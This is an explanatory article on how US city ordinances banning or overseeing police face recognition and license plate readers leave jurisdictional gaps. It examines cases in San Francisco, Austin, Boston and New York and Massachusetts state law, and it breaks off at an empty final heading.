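# Jurisdictional gaps in local oversight of AI surveillance

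## What local surveillance laws do and whom they bind

Local surveillance laws are ordinances that control how American cities and counties let their own departments watch people. Most of the debate over them concerns the police. The tools they cover include face recognition, license plate readers, gunshot detectors and software that monitors social media. San Francisco passed the first ban on face recognition in May 2019, and about two dozen cities had one by the end of 2021. A city's law generally binds only its own staff. The county sheriff, state police, federal agents and private companies can often use the same tools on the same streets, and a city police officer can sometimes get results from them that the city's law forbids the officer to produce.

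### How the tools work

A face search begins with a photo of someone the police cannot name, often a still from a security camera. The Congressional Research Service, in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), breaks the process into three steps. Software first detects a face in the image. It then measures the features and records them as a set of numbers, called a template. Finally, it compares that template with the templates of known people and gives each comparison a similarity score. A police search compares one face with a whole database, while a phone that unlocks for its owner does a simpler comparison with one stored face.

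The FBI runs a national database of this kind, which consists largely of mugshots. The *Biometric Technology Report* (2024), by the federal Departments of Homeland Security and Justice and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, describes how police departments search it. An officer submits a photo of the unknown person and gets back a ranked list of twenty candidates, unless the department has chosen another number between two and fifty. The search always returns a list, so if the person is not in the database, every face on the list belongs to somebody else. A trained officer therefore has to compare the candidates by eye and look for other evidence, and FBI rules forbid police to act on the candidate photos alone.

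Many departments have no face search system of their own. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, notes that big-city forces such as New York's and Detroit's may have in-house systems and staff, while many more local departments turn to state agencies. State and local police are also the main users of the FBI's database, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. Police commonly send photos to another government even where no law restricts them, so the practice did not begin as a way around the bans.

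Live face recognition starts with a watch list of people the police want to find. Software compares every face that passes a camera with the list, whether or not a crime has taken place, and sends an alert when it finds a match. British police use the method openly. The government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) reports that in tests at the settings the police use, the software had an 89% chance of spotting a person on the list. With a list of 10,000 images, the chance of a false alert was at worst 1 in 6,000. On a street that 60,000 people pass in a day, that worst case would mean about ten false alerts, though the factsheet puts the rate in practice far lower.

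Live face recognition on public streets is rare in the United States. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes one large program, run by a private organization in New Orleans. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), recalls that police in Tampa, Florida, tried the method in a busy neighborhood in 2001 and stopped using it after it failed to identify anyone in their database. Between that trial and the news of the New Orleans program, Stanley knew of only three places that had installed such cameras. All three installations were small, and two of the places quickly backed off.

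A license plate reader photographs passing cars, reads each plate and stores it with the time and place. The Congressional Research Service's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2025) distinguishes fixed cameras, such as those on light poles or bridges, from mobile ones on police cars or private vehicles. The readings may go into a government or company database that police can search. Because the camera records every passing car, an officer can later look up where a car has been even if nobody suspected its owner at the time. *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2024), also from the Congressional Research Service, cites a 2020 federal survey in which every police department serving more than a million residents used plate readers, as did nearly 90% of sheriffs' offices with at least 500 deputies.

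### Who polices an American city

Several law enforcement agencies may work in the same American city, and they answer to different people. The city police department normally answers to the mayor and the council. In most states, voters elect a county sheriff, who runs the jail and may patrol or investigate inside city limits. The state police answer to the governor, and federal agencies such as the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) answer to officials in Washington.

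Several of these governments may also work together in one body. A fusion center is a joint office where local, state and federal agencies pool and analyze police information. A joint task force is a standing team of local and federal officers, usually under a federal agency. Task forces are a large part of federal police work. DHS, DOJ and OSTP counted more than 6,000 special agents at ICE in 2024, working with over 2,800 task force officers from partner agencies.

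The agencies also use each other's systems, sometimes with little record-keeping. In 2021 GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed fourteen federal agencies that used face recognition in criminal investigations. All fourteen used systems owned by non-federal bodies, and only one knew which of those systems its employees were using.

A city gets its power to make rules from its state. The federal Constitution does not mention cities, and each state decides, through its constitution, its statutes and the charters it allows, how far a city may govern itself. A broad grant of this power is commonly called home rule. A council's authority over its own police can therefore differ from state to state. In Wisconsin, a state law known as Act 12 lets Milwaukee's police chief set department policy, and the city council can change or reject that policy only with a two-thirds vote, which FOX6 News,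 in *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned*, puts at 10 of 15 members.

The Milwaukee police announced in February 2026 that they would "voluntarily issue a moratorium" on facial recognition, according to *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026). A moratorium of this kind is department policy rather than a legal ban, and a chief who can adopt a policy can normally withdraw it. An ordinance stays in force until the council votes to change it or a higher government overrides it.

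### Ban ordinances and oversight ordinances

Local surveillance laws come in two main forms. A ban ordinance forbids city departments from using a named technology, usually face recognition. An oversight ordinance lets departments use surveillance tools, but only under a policy that elected officials have approved, with regular reports afterwards. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) contains both in a single chapter, which bans face recognition and requires approval for almost every other surveillance tool, from plate readers to body cameras.

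In San Francisco, a department that wants a surveillance tool first writes an impact report on how it works, what it costs and how it may affect civil liberties. A city technology committee uses the report to draft a policy, which it discusses at a public hearing. The Board of Supervisors, the city's council, then votes on the policy as an ordinance. The department needs this approval before it seeks money for a tool, buys or borrows one, or uses an old one in a new way. It also needs approval before it agrees to share an outside body's tool or regularly receive data from one. Once the tool is running, the department reports on it every year, including how often it shared data and with whom.

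The City of San Francisco's public *Surveillance Technology Inventory* lists license plate readers at the airport, ankle monitors for people on probation, security cameras at the Asian Art Museum, and software that monitors the web activity of young people in detention who take online college courses.

The 2019 law did not bind everyone equally, even within the city government. San Francisco is both a city and a county, so it has its own sheriff and district attorney, and either could claim an exemption for investigations and prosecutions. To do so, the official had to certify in writing that a specific tool was necessary, and either explain how compliance would obstruct the work or declare that giving the explanation would obstruct it. The district attorney's office filed an exemption letter in February 2025. The ban on face recognition also did not apply to federally regulated facilities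 at the airport and the port.

Many oversight ordinances stem from Community Control Over Police Surveillance, a campaign that the ACLU and its partners launched in September 2016. According to the ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches with First Wave of Legislation*, officials in 11 cities announced bills on the same day. The measures included council approval and public hearings for police surveillance tools. The ACLU also offered a model bill, which cities adapted. Boston's version bars departments from funding, acquiring or using surveillance technology without the council's express approval.

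The ACLU of Massachusetts counted Boston's law as the 22nd of its kind, and the ACLU of Georgia later counted 26 cities with such laws. Both say the laws cover nearly 18 million people, so at least one of the population figures is probably out of date.

### The wave of laws since 2019

San Francisco's supervisors justified their ban in the ordinance itself, finding that the danger face recognition posed to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits" and that the technology would make racial injustice worse. MuckRock's *With federal facial recognition regulation stalled, local legislators start to step in*, published in June 2019, reported that Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, were considering their own laws. It also warned that local ordinances could not fully limit how the federal government or private companies used the technology.

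Private use was an obvious gap from the start. The Policing Project, in *The growing world of face recognition legislation* (2019), pointed out that a San Francisco landlord could still use face recognition to decide who entered a building. Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020. According to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021), its ban covered the police as well as restaurants and other private places open to the public, with an exception for anyone who had to use the technology to comply with federal, state or local law. Portland shows that a city can sometimes bind people outside its own government, though most bans did not do so.

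Boston passed its ban in June 2020, and Pittsburgh followed in the same month as Portland. Madison, Wisconsin, voted 17 to 2 that December for a ban with exemptions for its police, as The Daily Cardinal reported in *Madison City Council passes ban on facial recognition technology* (2020). Minneapolis passed a ban unanimously in February 2021.

Cities then began passing fewer facial recognition bans. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 city bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021, and none in 2022 or the first half of 2023. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributed the change to a surge in crime and to lobbying by the software's developers. States kept passing laws, mostly ones that limited the technology without banning it. Laperruque's *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition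 Surveillance* (2025) counted fifteen states with laws restricting police use by the end of 2024.

In 2026 several councils turned their attention to license plate readers and police databases. Urbana, Illinois, decided in August to require council approval for new police technology and databases, according to WAND-TV's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*. By mid-October Tempe had become the first city in Arizona to ban all plate readers, De Young (2026) reported in *Tempe becomes first in Arizona to ban all Flock-like cameras*, whose title refers to Flock Safety, a company that sells plate readers.

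It is hard to give a firm count of the face recognition bans in force at the end of 2026, because the total depends on whether a law with police exemptions counts as a ban, and repeals have to be subtracted. Totals disagreed even when the laws were new. VICE's *Facial Recognition Is Racist. Why Aren't More Cities Banning It?* called Minneapolis the 16th city to pass a ban, but Biometric Update had put the total at about 18 six weeks earlier. The Star's *US states push back against use of facial recognition by police* (2021) counted nearly two dozen cities by May of that year, but it included any city that had "limited" government use.

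### Five roles and the definition of a gap

A sentence such as "the police used face recognition" can hide several different people. Suppose a city detective emails a photo to an analyst at the sheriff's office, the analyst runs it through a database that belongs to the state, and a city patrol officer later arrests the man whose name came back. Any use of a surveillance tool involves five roles, though one person may fill more than one of them:

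- The owner is the person or body to whom the system belongs (here, the state).
- The operator runs the search or watches the alerts (the sheriff's analyst).
- The requester asks for the search (the detective).
- The recipient gets the result (the detective again).
- The actor does something because of the result, such as making a stop or an arrest (the patrol officer).

A jurisdictional gap exists when a local law binds the person in one of these roles, but someone it does not bind carries out the step it forbids. If the city in the example forbids its staff only to own or operate a face search system, the detective has broken no rule, because the sheriff's analyst, whom the city's law does not bind, ran the search.

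This is why EFF argues that a city must also forbid its staff to acquire or use information derived from face recognition. Such a clause binds the recipient and the actor, and a request clause binds the person who asks, but neither binds the analyst. A council can close some gaps by rewording its law, but others lie beyond its authority. For example, if the sheriff's office runs the search for its own case and its own deputy makes the arrest, all five roles lie outside the city government, so a law for city staff would not apply however it was worded.

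The Markup examined 17 bans in early 2021 and found that officials in six of the cities acknowledged loopholes through which their police could still obtain face recognition results. The cities were Pittsburgh, Boston, Madison, Alameda in California, and Northampton and Easthampton in Massachusetts. These acknowledgments show what officials believed the law allowed, but don't measure how often police used the loopholes. The head of the fusion center that serves the San Francisco area told The Markup that the city's ban did not apply to the center and that it ran a face search whenever it received a request to identify someone.

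Repealing a surveillance law is different from leaving a gap in its coverage. Reuters reported in May 2022 that Virginia would end its prohibition on local police use of face recognition that July, a year after approving it. A local officer who ran a search that August would not have been exploiting a gap, because the prohibition was no longer in force.

Plain disobedience also differs in principle from a jurisdictional gap, because an officer bound by the law does something it forbids. In practice, telling the two apart depends on how one reads the ordinance. Northampton's police chief told The Markup that the department could use face recognition results from outside agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, replied that the city's law forbade the police to spend any resources on face recognition, including staff time, and contained no exceptions. The chief's reading leaves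 a gap in the law for conduct that Marlow's reading prohibits.

New Orleans has had a similar dispute over the meaning of "use." Its ordinance allows the police only limited use of face recognition. Emails obtained by a researcher show officers still sending photos to the private camera network in November 2025, months after a supposed pause. Stanley calls this a violation of city law. The police department dismissed the researcher's complaints, saying that a request to the network was not a "use" of the technology.

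## Asking another agency to run a face search

The New Orleans police's distinction matters elsewhere too, because a ban can cover some acts in a search and miss others. Four such acts are possessing the technology (the owner's role), using it (the operator's), requesting a search and receiving the result. A department possesses the technology even if it only has an account with a company that runs it, and it receives a result even if it never asked for one.

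If a city bans only possession of a face search system, a detective can still go to the sheriff's office and run a search on the sheriff's account. If the city also bans use, the detective can email the sheriff's analyst and ask for a search. Even if requests are banned too, the analyst may send a result unprompted. A ban on receiving results would cover that, but officers cannot control what others send them. The council would therefore need an exception for accidental receipt, and people will then argue over what counts as accidental.

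A request clause forbids a department from asking someone else to run a search the department may not run itself. An officer breaks the clause by asking, even if the search finds nobody, and the officer's email can prove the violation. Proof is harder if the officer asks by phone, or if the other agency searches every photo it gets and nobody needs to ask. Boston's ban has a request clause, while San Francisco's mentions requests only in its exception for search results received by accident.

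### San Francisco's ban and its amendment

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (May 2019) made it unlawful for any city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology or "any information obtained from" it. The definition of the technology included any semi-automated process that helps identify a person by their face, so it would cover a list of candidates that an analyst then checks by eye. The ban applied regardless of who owned the computer, so a San Francisco officer could not lawfully use a face recognition match from a neighboring police force.

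The supervisors excused "inadvertent or unintentional" receipt or use of such information if the department had not requested or solicited it and if the department logged the event in its annual surveillance report.

In December 2019 all eleven San Francisco supervisors voted for the amendment *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2019), whose stated aims included letting departments acquire and keep face recognition technology under certain conditions. Many ordinary devices have the technology built in, such as phones that unlock when their owner looks at them, and a department that bought one would have obtained something the law banned. The amendment lets a department keep such a device if it needs the device for essential work, did not buy it for the face recognition, cannot delete that feature and does not use it.

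The supervisors also added the phrase "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device" to the ban on departments obtaining, retaining, accessing or using face recognition technology, and to the ban on information obtained from it. The change took effect on January 20, 2020, before any of the search requests the police have since disclosed.

### Two readings of the amended ban

The nine words may describe where the software runs. In that case the ban covers searches on the city's own equipment, but not a match that a neighboring agency produces on its own computer. They may instead describe where the officer gets the information. An officer who opened the agency's email on a city computer would then be obtaining banned information on a city device.

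The narrow reading, in which the ban covers only software that runs on city equipment, fits the grammar better because the added words come directly after "Face Recognition Technology." The amendment's history also gives it some support. The new exceptions for built-in features solved the problem with phones on their own, so the supervisors had no obvious need for the nine words unless they meant to narrow the ban.

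On that reading, subsection (k) of the current San Francisco Administrative Code would also help the police. Under that subsection, the surveillance chapter does not restrict a department from receiving or using information that outsiders gather with surveillance technology, unless the face recognition ban or an approved policy does so. If the ban does not cover a match made by a neighboring agency, the officer may use it under subsection (k).

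Yet subsection (k) is also one of the best arguments for the broad reading, in which the ban covers a neighbor's match. The subsection deals only with information that outsiders gather, and it makes an exception for whatever the face recognition ban restricts. That exception would have almost nothing to apply to if the ban never covered an outsider's search. The excuse for accidental receipt, now subsection (e), also supports the broad reading. A department can hardly receive results from its own equipment by accident and without asking, so the excuse makes much more sense if results can come from outside. The nine words would still serve a purpose under this reading, since they would keep the ban from covering an employee's private phone.

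Both subsections repeat wording from the May 2019 text, under which the ban clearly covered outside results, and the supervisors may have kept that wording without considering how the new words would affect it. Still, courts generally prefer a reading that gives every clause an effect, and the stated aims of the amendment did not include letting the police use other agencies' searches. The broad reading is probably better, though the drafting makes the narrow one plausible. Even on the broad reading, an officer who opened the match on a private phone might escape the ban.

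The police themselves adopted the broad reading. On January 28, 2021, the department sent all its members Bulletin 21-011, which described obtaining or using face recognition information "from city or non-city entities" as unlawful, with very narrow exceptions. When *Washington Post* reporter MacMillan (2024) later asked about officers' requests to outside agencies, police spokesman Evan Sernoffsky said the requests had violated the ordinance. These statements carry some weight because the police had an interest in a narrow reading. But they do not bind a court, and a later chief could withdraw the bulletin.

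San Francisco's voters loosened the surveillance law in March 2024 with Proposition E, which lets the police start using a new tool and submit a policy for it within a year. This one-year allowance does not extend to face recognition, because the ban on it applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter. KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024) nevertheless described the measure as weakening the ban.

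### The requests that San Francisco's police disclosed

San Francisco officers asked outside agencies for face searches both before and after the bulletin. In a memo of February 10, 2023, the San Francisco Police Department (2023) told the supervisors about four requests. Two officers made them, both from a city police unit that the memo calls a task force, though it was not a joint one with federal agents. Three of the requests went to a fusion center, which Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* identifies as the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC). The fourth went to the police in neighboring Daly City.

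| Date of request | Officer | Crime under investigation | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 20, 2020 | A | Robbery of a woman on May 13, 2020 | Fusion center |
| May 28, 2020 | A | Robbery of a woman on February 25, 2020, and assault on an elderly man on March 10, 2020 | Fusion center |
| June 17, 2021 | B | Stabbing on June 10, 2021 | Fusion center |
| June 23, 2021 | B | The same stabbing | Daly City police |

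None of the searches produced a match. In the stabbing case, the police also sent three alerts asking San Francisco officers and other agencies to identify the suspect. A San Francisco officer recognized the person and told Officer B on July 3, and an arrest and charges followed.

MacMillan counted at least five searches, while the department counted four requests. The counts differ because the department listed photos that Officer A sent from two separate crimes on May 28, 2020 as one request. The department also referred to three criminal incidents, although its entries describe four crimes. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* puts the number of admitted violations at six, one more than the memo accounts for.

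San Francisco's ordinance may also cover a search that returns no match. It forbids a department to obtain information from face recognition, and an officer who learns that a suspect is not in a database has arguably obtained information. A clause banning requests would apply whether or not the search found a match, because the officer would break the law by asking.

Ignorance of the law may explain some of the requests. The ordinance took effect on July 15, 2019, and the department held its first training on it 14 months later, on September 17, 2020. Officer A made both requests between those dates. Officer B's requests came nine months after the training and almost five months after the bulletin went to every member of the department, so ignorance is a much weaker explanation for them.

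The police internal affairs division investigated Officer A's requests, and the Department of Police Accountability, a civilian oversight agency, investigated Officer B's. The memo gives no outcome for either inquiry. MacMillan asked in 2024 whether the police department had disciplined anyone, and Sernoffsky declined to answer because discipline is a personnel matter. The department itself had faced no consequences from the city.

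The police may have made more than the four requests. Secure Justice, a nonprofit that monitors police surveillance, sued the city in July 2024. KALW reports that the group alleges officers' emails show other requests that the department left out of its annual reports. The complaint, quoted in 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025), also alleges that Secure Justice received documents in 2021 confirming that the police were outsourcing face searches to Daly City and NCRIC. If so, an outside group knew of the practice more than a year before the department's memo to the supervisors. The Voice of San Francisco later described the case as ongoing. A ruling on the face recognition claim could require a judge to choose between the two readings of the ban.

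The San Francisco Police Department's public list of its annual surveillance reports runs to 2024 but includes no report on face recognition after the 2023 memo. Officers may have made no more requests, or the department may not have reported them.

### The match that San Francisco's police did not request

A gun case from 2020 is harder to judge than the requests in the memo. San Francisco police issued a bulletin with a surveillance camera photo of a man suspected of illegally firing a gun, and asked neighboring agencies to help locate him. NCRIC ran the photo through its face search software, found a match and sent it back. The city's ban did not bind NCRIC, and Techdirt's *California Intelligence Center's Facial Recognition Searches Are Turning Good Evidence Into Illegally-Obtained Evidence* (2020) pointed out that California's statewide restriction covered only body cameras.

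The police said they had not asked NCRIC for a face search. They also told The Markup that several officers had recognized the suspect on their own before the match arrived. City officials still insisted that the ban prevented the department from using NCRIC's identification.

Under the broad reading of the ban, the police would need the excuse for accidental receipt, whose first condition is that they did not "request or solicit" the information from face recognition. The bulletin asked for help finding a man, and an officer in another town could have helped just by recognizing him. But NCRIC, according to its director, runs a face search on every photo it is asked to identify. A department that knows this and sends the center a bulletin can expect a face search even if the bulletin doesn't mention one.

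There is some evidence that San Francisco's police could have expected a face search. EFF told the city's public records appeals body that two officers from the department's special investigations unit worked at NCRIC and that the police chief chaired the center's executive board. When EFF asked the department for its records on face recognition and its relationship with the center, the department at first produced only a statement to reporters. After EFF complained, it released 20 more pages, including the bulletin. The department said it could not find any agreement governing its partnership with NCRIC. The appeals body ruled unanimously that the department had violated state and local records laws, and ordered a new search for records. None of this proves that the officer who sent the bulletin expected a face search, but after the 2020 match became public, the department had good reason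 to expect that it could happen again.

The excuse also covers only "inadvertent or unintentional" receipt and use. Opening an email without knowing what is in it may be inadvertent, but an officer who reads that a name came from a face search and then makes an arrest because of it is using the information on purpose. The department's claim that officers had already recognized the suspect is therefore important, because if it is true, they did not need the match. The claim is hard for an outsider to check, since nobody can easily tell how much a match influenced the officers who saw it.

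The department also had to log the match in its annual surveillance report. The 2023 memo lists only requests, and the 2020 match is not among them. Unless the department recorded the match elsewhere, the excuse would fail for this reason even if the bulletin was not a solicitation.

Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's district attorney at the time of the gun case, told MacMillan he had seen evidence that the police commonly sent out "be on the lookout" fliers and other agencies ran the photos through their own software, which he said gave the police plausible deniability. Sernoffsky called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory" and denied that the police routinely did so. The public record confirms one such match. The police kept using bulletins and sent three alerts in the 2021 stabbing case, but the memo does not indicate whether any agency ran a face search in response.

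After the gun case, the police told The Markup that they could no longer use any identification that came from face recognition. NCRIC's director, Mike Sena, did not intend to stop sending them matches. He told MacMillan that he was not trying to make anyone violate a policy, but that his center would not "just sit on" a lead to a murder suspect. A San Francisco rule cannot make NCRIC withhold a match, but the police could print on every bulletin that they cannot accept face search results. That would at least make it difficult to describe the bulletin as a request for a face search.

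### Austin's searches through a suburban police department

Austin, Texas, banned face recognition in June 2020 as part of a council resolution on policing. The resolution forbids city employees from using the technology or "information obtained" from it. It doesn't include San Francisco's language about city-issued devices. It allows exceptions for imminent threat or danger, but only with the city manager's approval.

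MacMillan found that Austin officers had nonetheless received the results of at least 13 face searches from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles north. Leander had an account with Clearview AI, which has a database of billions of images from social media and other websites. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers sent Leander at least six emails that explicitly asked for a face search. In at least seven other cases, Leander supplied results, but the documents do not show whether anyone in Austin had asked for them. MacMillan worked from public records and documents from anonymous sources, so the true total may be higher.

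One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin police officers passed his name around as someone who could help. A detective wrote to him in December 2022 that the robbery unit had recommended him.

Unlike San Francisco's requests, some of these searches appear to have produced suspects. One Austin officer replied "That's him!" to a set of photos from Leander, and the man in them was later charged with aggravated assault. Another search led to a 20-year-old whom prosecutors accused of robbing a convenience store. He said he was innocent, but prosecutors argued that he had the same hand tattoo as the robber and had worn the same clothes in a video on social media. Both men were awaiting trial when MacMillan's article appeared, so the cases do not show whether the software had picked the right people.

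This wording left Austin little or no gap to exploit. The Leander officer was free to run the searches, but an Austin officer who used the results was using information obtained from face recognition. This applies to any of the 13 searches whose results an Austin officer used, even if nobody requested the search. A clause covering only requests would have applied with any certainty to just the six explicit ones. An Austin police spokeswoman said that neither the department nor city officials had ever authorized these uses, which also makes the emergency exception hard to invoke. The department said it had begun to investigate.

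Clearview's own rules did not prevent the exchange either. The company forbids its police customers to share access with anyone outside their agency, but its software made it easy to export results. In 2023 Clearview told customers that it would restrict exports, partly because people without training might make more mistakes with the results. The Leander officer appears to have kept sharing results afterwards by pasting images into emails. Like a ban on possession, a rule about who may log in does not control what happens to the results.

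### A fire marshal's search for the New York police

New York City does not ban police face recognition, and the limits on searches come from the NYPD's own policy. The current version, *Facial Recognition* (2026), provides for comparing an unknown face with arrest and parole photos. In *People v. Zuhdi A.*, detectives obtained a much wider search through another city department.

The police wanted to identify a pro-Palestinian protester at Columbia University whom they suspected of throwing an object at a student. According to the Legal Aid Society (2025), a public defender organization, the department's own systems failed to identify him. A fire marshal from the city's fire department then ran a search with Clearview AI, a tool that police policy did not approve. The marshal gave detectives the results, along with altered images and driver records that police officers need special permission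 to see.

Emails in the court's decision show how closely the marshal and the detective worked together. According to the Legal Aid Society (2025), the marshal sent the detective screenshots of face recognition matches and offered to get a driver's license photo if the detective could supply a name. The detective replied with a name, date of birth and license number, and the marshal answered "Bingo." internetcases' *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case* adds that an altered photo went into the lineup that led to the defendant's identification.

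In June 2025 the judge found that the fire department had done "what the NYPD could not." The fire department had acted as a law enforcement agency, so prosecutors had to give the defense its records, but had not done so. The judge dismissed the case on speedy trial and due process grounds, which did not depend on a ban on face recognition.

New York's council could close this gap more easily than Austin or San Francisco could control neighboring agencies, because the detective and the fire marshal both worked for the city. The police policy applied only to the police, but an ordinance like San Francisco's, which covers city departments in general, would have applied to the marshal too.

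The New York Amsterdam News' *Probe NYPD misuse of facial recognition, Legal Aid urges inspector general* (2025) reported that the Legal Aid Society asked the city's Department of Investigation in August 2025 to look into the police department's apparent violations of its own policies. The inspector general for the police, who works within the Department of Investigation, published a report on November 17, 2026. According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, the inspector general found that the police largely complied with the city's law on disclosing surveillance tools but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping for face recognition. The police department said it was reviewing the findings.

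## Exceptions for evidence and systems from other governments

Austin's council left its police almost no lawful way to use face searches run by neighboring agencies. Other councils deliberately allowed such use through an other-agency exception, which lets a department use systems run by another government or results from them. An officer who relies on such an exception breaks no rule, so better training or discipline will not close the gap. The council has to change the wording, as Boston's did while its ban was still a draft.

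### Boston's ban as filed and as passed

The *Ordinance Banning Facial Recognition Technology in Boston*, which City Councilors Michelle Wu and Ricardo Arroyo filed on May 6, 2020, would have barred the city from obtaining, retaining, possessing, accessing or using a face recognition system or information derived from one. It also covered contractors, vendors and anyone else acting on the city's behalf, so the police could not have avoided the ban by hiring a company to run their searches.

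One exception removed much of this restriction by letting the police use evidence about a specific crime even if a face recognition system had generated it, no matter who had asked for the search. A Boston detective could have emailed a suspect's photo to the State Police and relied on whatever name came back. The text covered only "using" such evidence, not obtaining it, but permission to use evidence would mean little if the police could not lawfully get it.

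At least one Boston detective had already made such requests. In an email from about April 2019, published by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2021), the detective sent the State Police "an additional facial recognition request" over a stolen package. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Face Recognition at the Massachusetts State Police (MSP)* reports that the state's motor vehicle registry had also been running face searches for other agencies for years.

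A Boston City Council committee recorded in June 2020 that the city's police did not use face recognition, because it was unreliable. The police may not have run the software themselves, but the statement was misleading about their requests for other agencies to run it. Crockford and Falcon-Morano (2020), in *Proposed Ordinance Banning Face Surveillance in the City of Boston*, testified for the ACLU that the department had used face recognition to identify defendants and had failed to tell them.

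The committee held a hearing on June 9 and a working session ten days later, where it considered changes that Arroyo and EFF offered. The Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020) contains the amended text of June 24, which the council passed unanimously. The police may still use face recognition evidence about a specific crime, but only if it was "not generated by or at the request of" the city or anyone acting for it. Boston's request clause, as quoted here, would have stopped the detective in the package theft from using a match, because the State Police would have produced it at his request.

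The final exception is still broad in other ways:

- It covers matches from any outsider, including a shop with its own cameras.
- It applies to every crime, however minor.
- It doesn't require an officer to find out where a tip came from or to record that face recognition produced it.

The "specific crime" requirement excludes some uses. If a federal agency sent Boston a list of everyone its software had recognized at a peaceful march, the police could not keep the list under this exception.

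What counts as a request is less clear. Boston could face the same argument as San Francisco if its police sent out a bulletin and another agency answered with a match. Shared video raises a similar problem because, according to the City of Boston (2025), neighboring police may ask for recorded footage from the city's cameras, and the department can also grant them live access. If an outside agency obtained footage for its own case, ran a face search and sent Boston a name, Boston would not have requested the search. But if a Boston detective handed over the footage hoping for that result, a court would have to decide whether doing so counted as a request.

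The council also narrowed a clause about permits. The draft barred the city from issuing a permit, or making any other agreement, that authorized a third party to use face recognition. The final clause applies only to a third party acting "on behalf of Boston." The city could therefore authorize a company to put face recognition cameras on city light poles for the company's own purposes, which the draft would have prohibited.

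The committee chair's summary says this change expands the ban to private surveillance under a government permit. It fits the draft better than the text the council passed, and a court would normally give the enacted text more weight than the summary. Connecticut Public (2020) reported at the time that the ordinance would not affect private companies or federal agencies such as the FBI.

The police also wanted to be sure the ordinance would let them use BriefCam, a program that searches and summarizes video, without its face recognition feature. The newest version included the feature, and Crockford and Falcon-Morano warned that a single update could let the police track people across the city's cameras. Police representatives told the committee that they could switch it off. The council added no exception for using the rest of the program. However, the ordinance's definition requires that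 a program "perform" face surveillance, and the police can still argue that BriefCam does not do so when face recognition is switched off.

### The state's channel for face searches

On December 31, 2020, six months after Boston's vote, Governor Charlie Baker signed a law on face searches that applies to every police department in Massachusetts. The legislature had first approved much stronger rules, but Baker struck them, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts.

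The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 220* took effect in July 2021 and was still in force in December 2025. The law allows the police to perform or request a face search only through a written request to the registrar of motor vehicles, the State Police or the FBI. They normally need a court order, and to get one they must offer "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable grounds to believe the information would be relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation, or would reduce a substantial risk of harm. This test is easier to meet than probable cause, the standard for a search warrant.

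The police can search without an order to identify a dead person, or in an emergency when there is a substantial risk of harm and no time to wait. They must write down the facts that made the situation an emergency and keep the search narrow. Every quarter, each department sends the state's public safety office a record of its searches, including the suspected crime, the database and the number of matches.

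Section 220 would let a Boston detective ask the State Police for a search this way, but the city's ban does not, because any match would be evidence generated at the request of a Boston official. A court order that the Boston police applied for would not change that, since they would still be requesting the search.

The better view is that Boston officers may not use the state channel. Under Section 220, an agency "may perform" a search for the listed purposes, and a lawyer for the police could argue that a city cannot take away a power the state granted. That argument is weak because the rest of the provision limits what the police may do, and nothing in it overrides local bans, although Boston and several other Massachusetts cities already had them when the legislature acted. An officer can also obey both laws by making no request.

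Boston police may still benefit from another agency's search. If a state trooper working on the same case decides to get a court order and run a search, a Boston detective can use the match because Boston did not request it. The detective only has to avoid prompting the trooper, but an outsider could hardly check whether that happened.

State law also narrows a gap the city left open. Suppose a suburban Massachusetts department runs a suspect's photo through Clearview AI and sends Boston the match without being asked. Boston's exception would allow a detective to use it. But Clearview is not one of the three permitted channels, so the suburban department has violated Section 220. State law lets police receive evidence from face recognition only if no Massachusetts agency or official knowingly solicited it, or helped obtain it, in violation of those rules. The Boston detective is therefore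 probably barred from accepting the match, though this is not certain, because Section 220 restricts performing and requesting searches but never directly forbids receiving a result.

The table applies the three texts to a match about a specific crime. The suburban department in it is in Massachusetts.

| How the match reaches a Boston detective | Boston's draft | Boston's final ban | Section 220 |
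|---|---|---|---|
| The detective asks the State Police, with a court order | Use allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A state trooper decides to run a search, with a court order, and shares the match | Use allowed | Use allowed | Allowed |
| The detective asks a suburban department that uses Clearview AI | Use allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The suburban department sends a Clearview match unasked | Use allowed | Use allowed | Probably forbidden |
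| A shop sends a match from its own cameras unasked | Use allowed | Use allowed | Allowed |

Boston's ban also covers software that Section 220 does not. The state defines a face search as an attempt to identify an unknown person by comparing the face with images of known people. Looking for a known person in stored video is therefore not a search under state law, but it is face surveillance under Boston's broader definition. The state has applied its definition narrowly. *Facial Recognition Searches*, the Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's first report under the law, omits a request to the State Police because the person in the photo had already been identified.

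The legislature may still replace these rules. A state commission recommended letting only the State Police search face databases, according to Biometric Update's *Massachusetts panel says use of facial recognition should be restricted*. In October 2025 a legislative committee endorsed the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission* (2025), a bill to replace Section 220.

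### Boston in the state's search records

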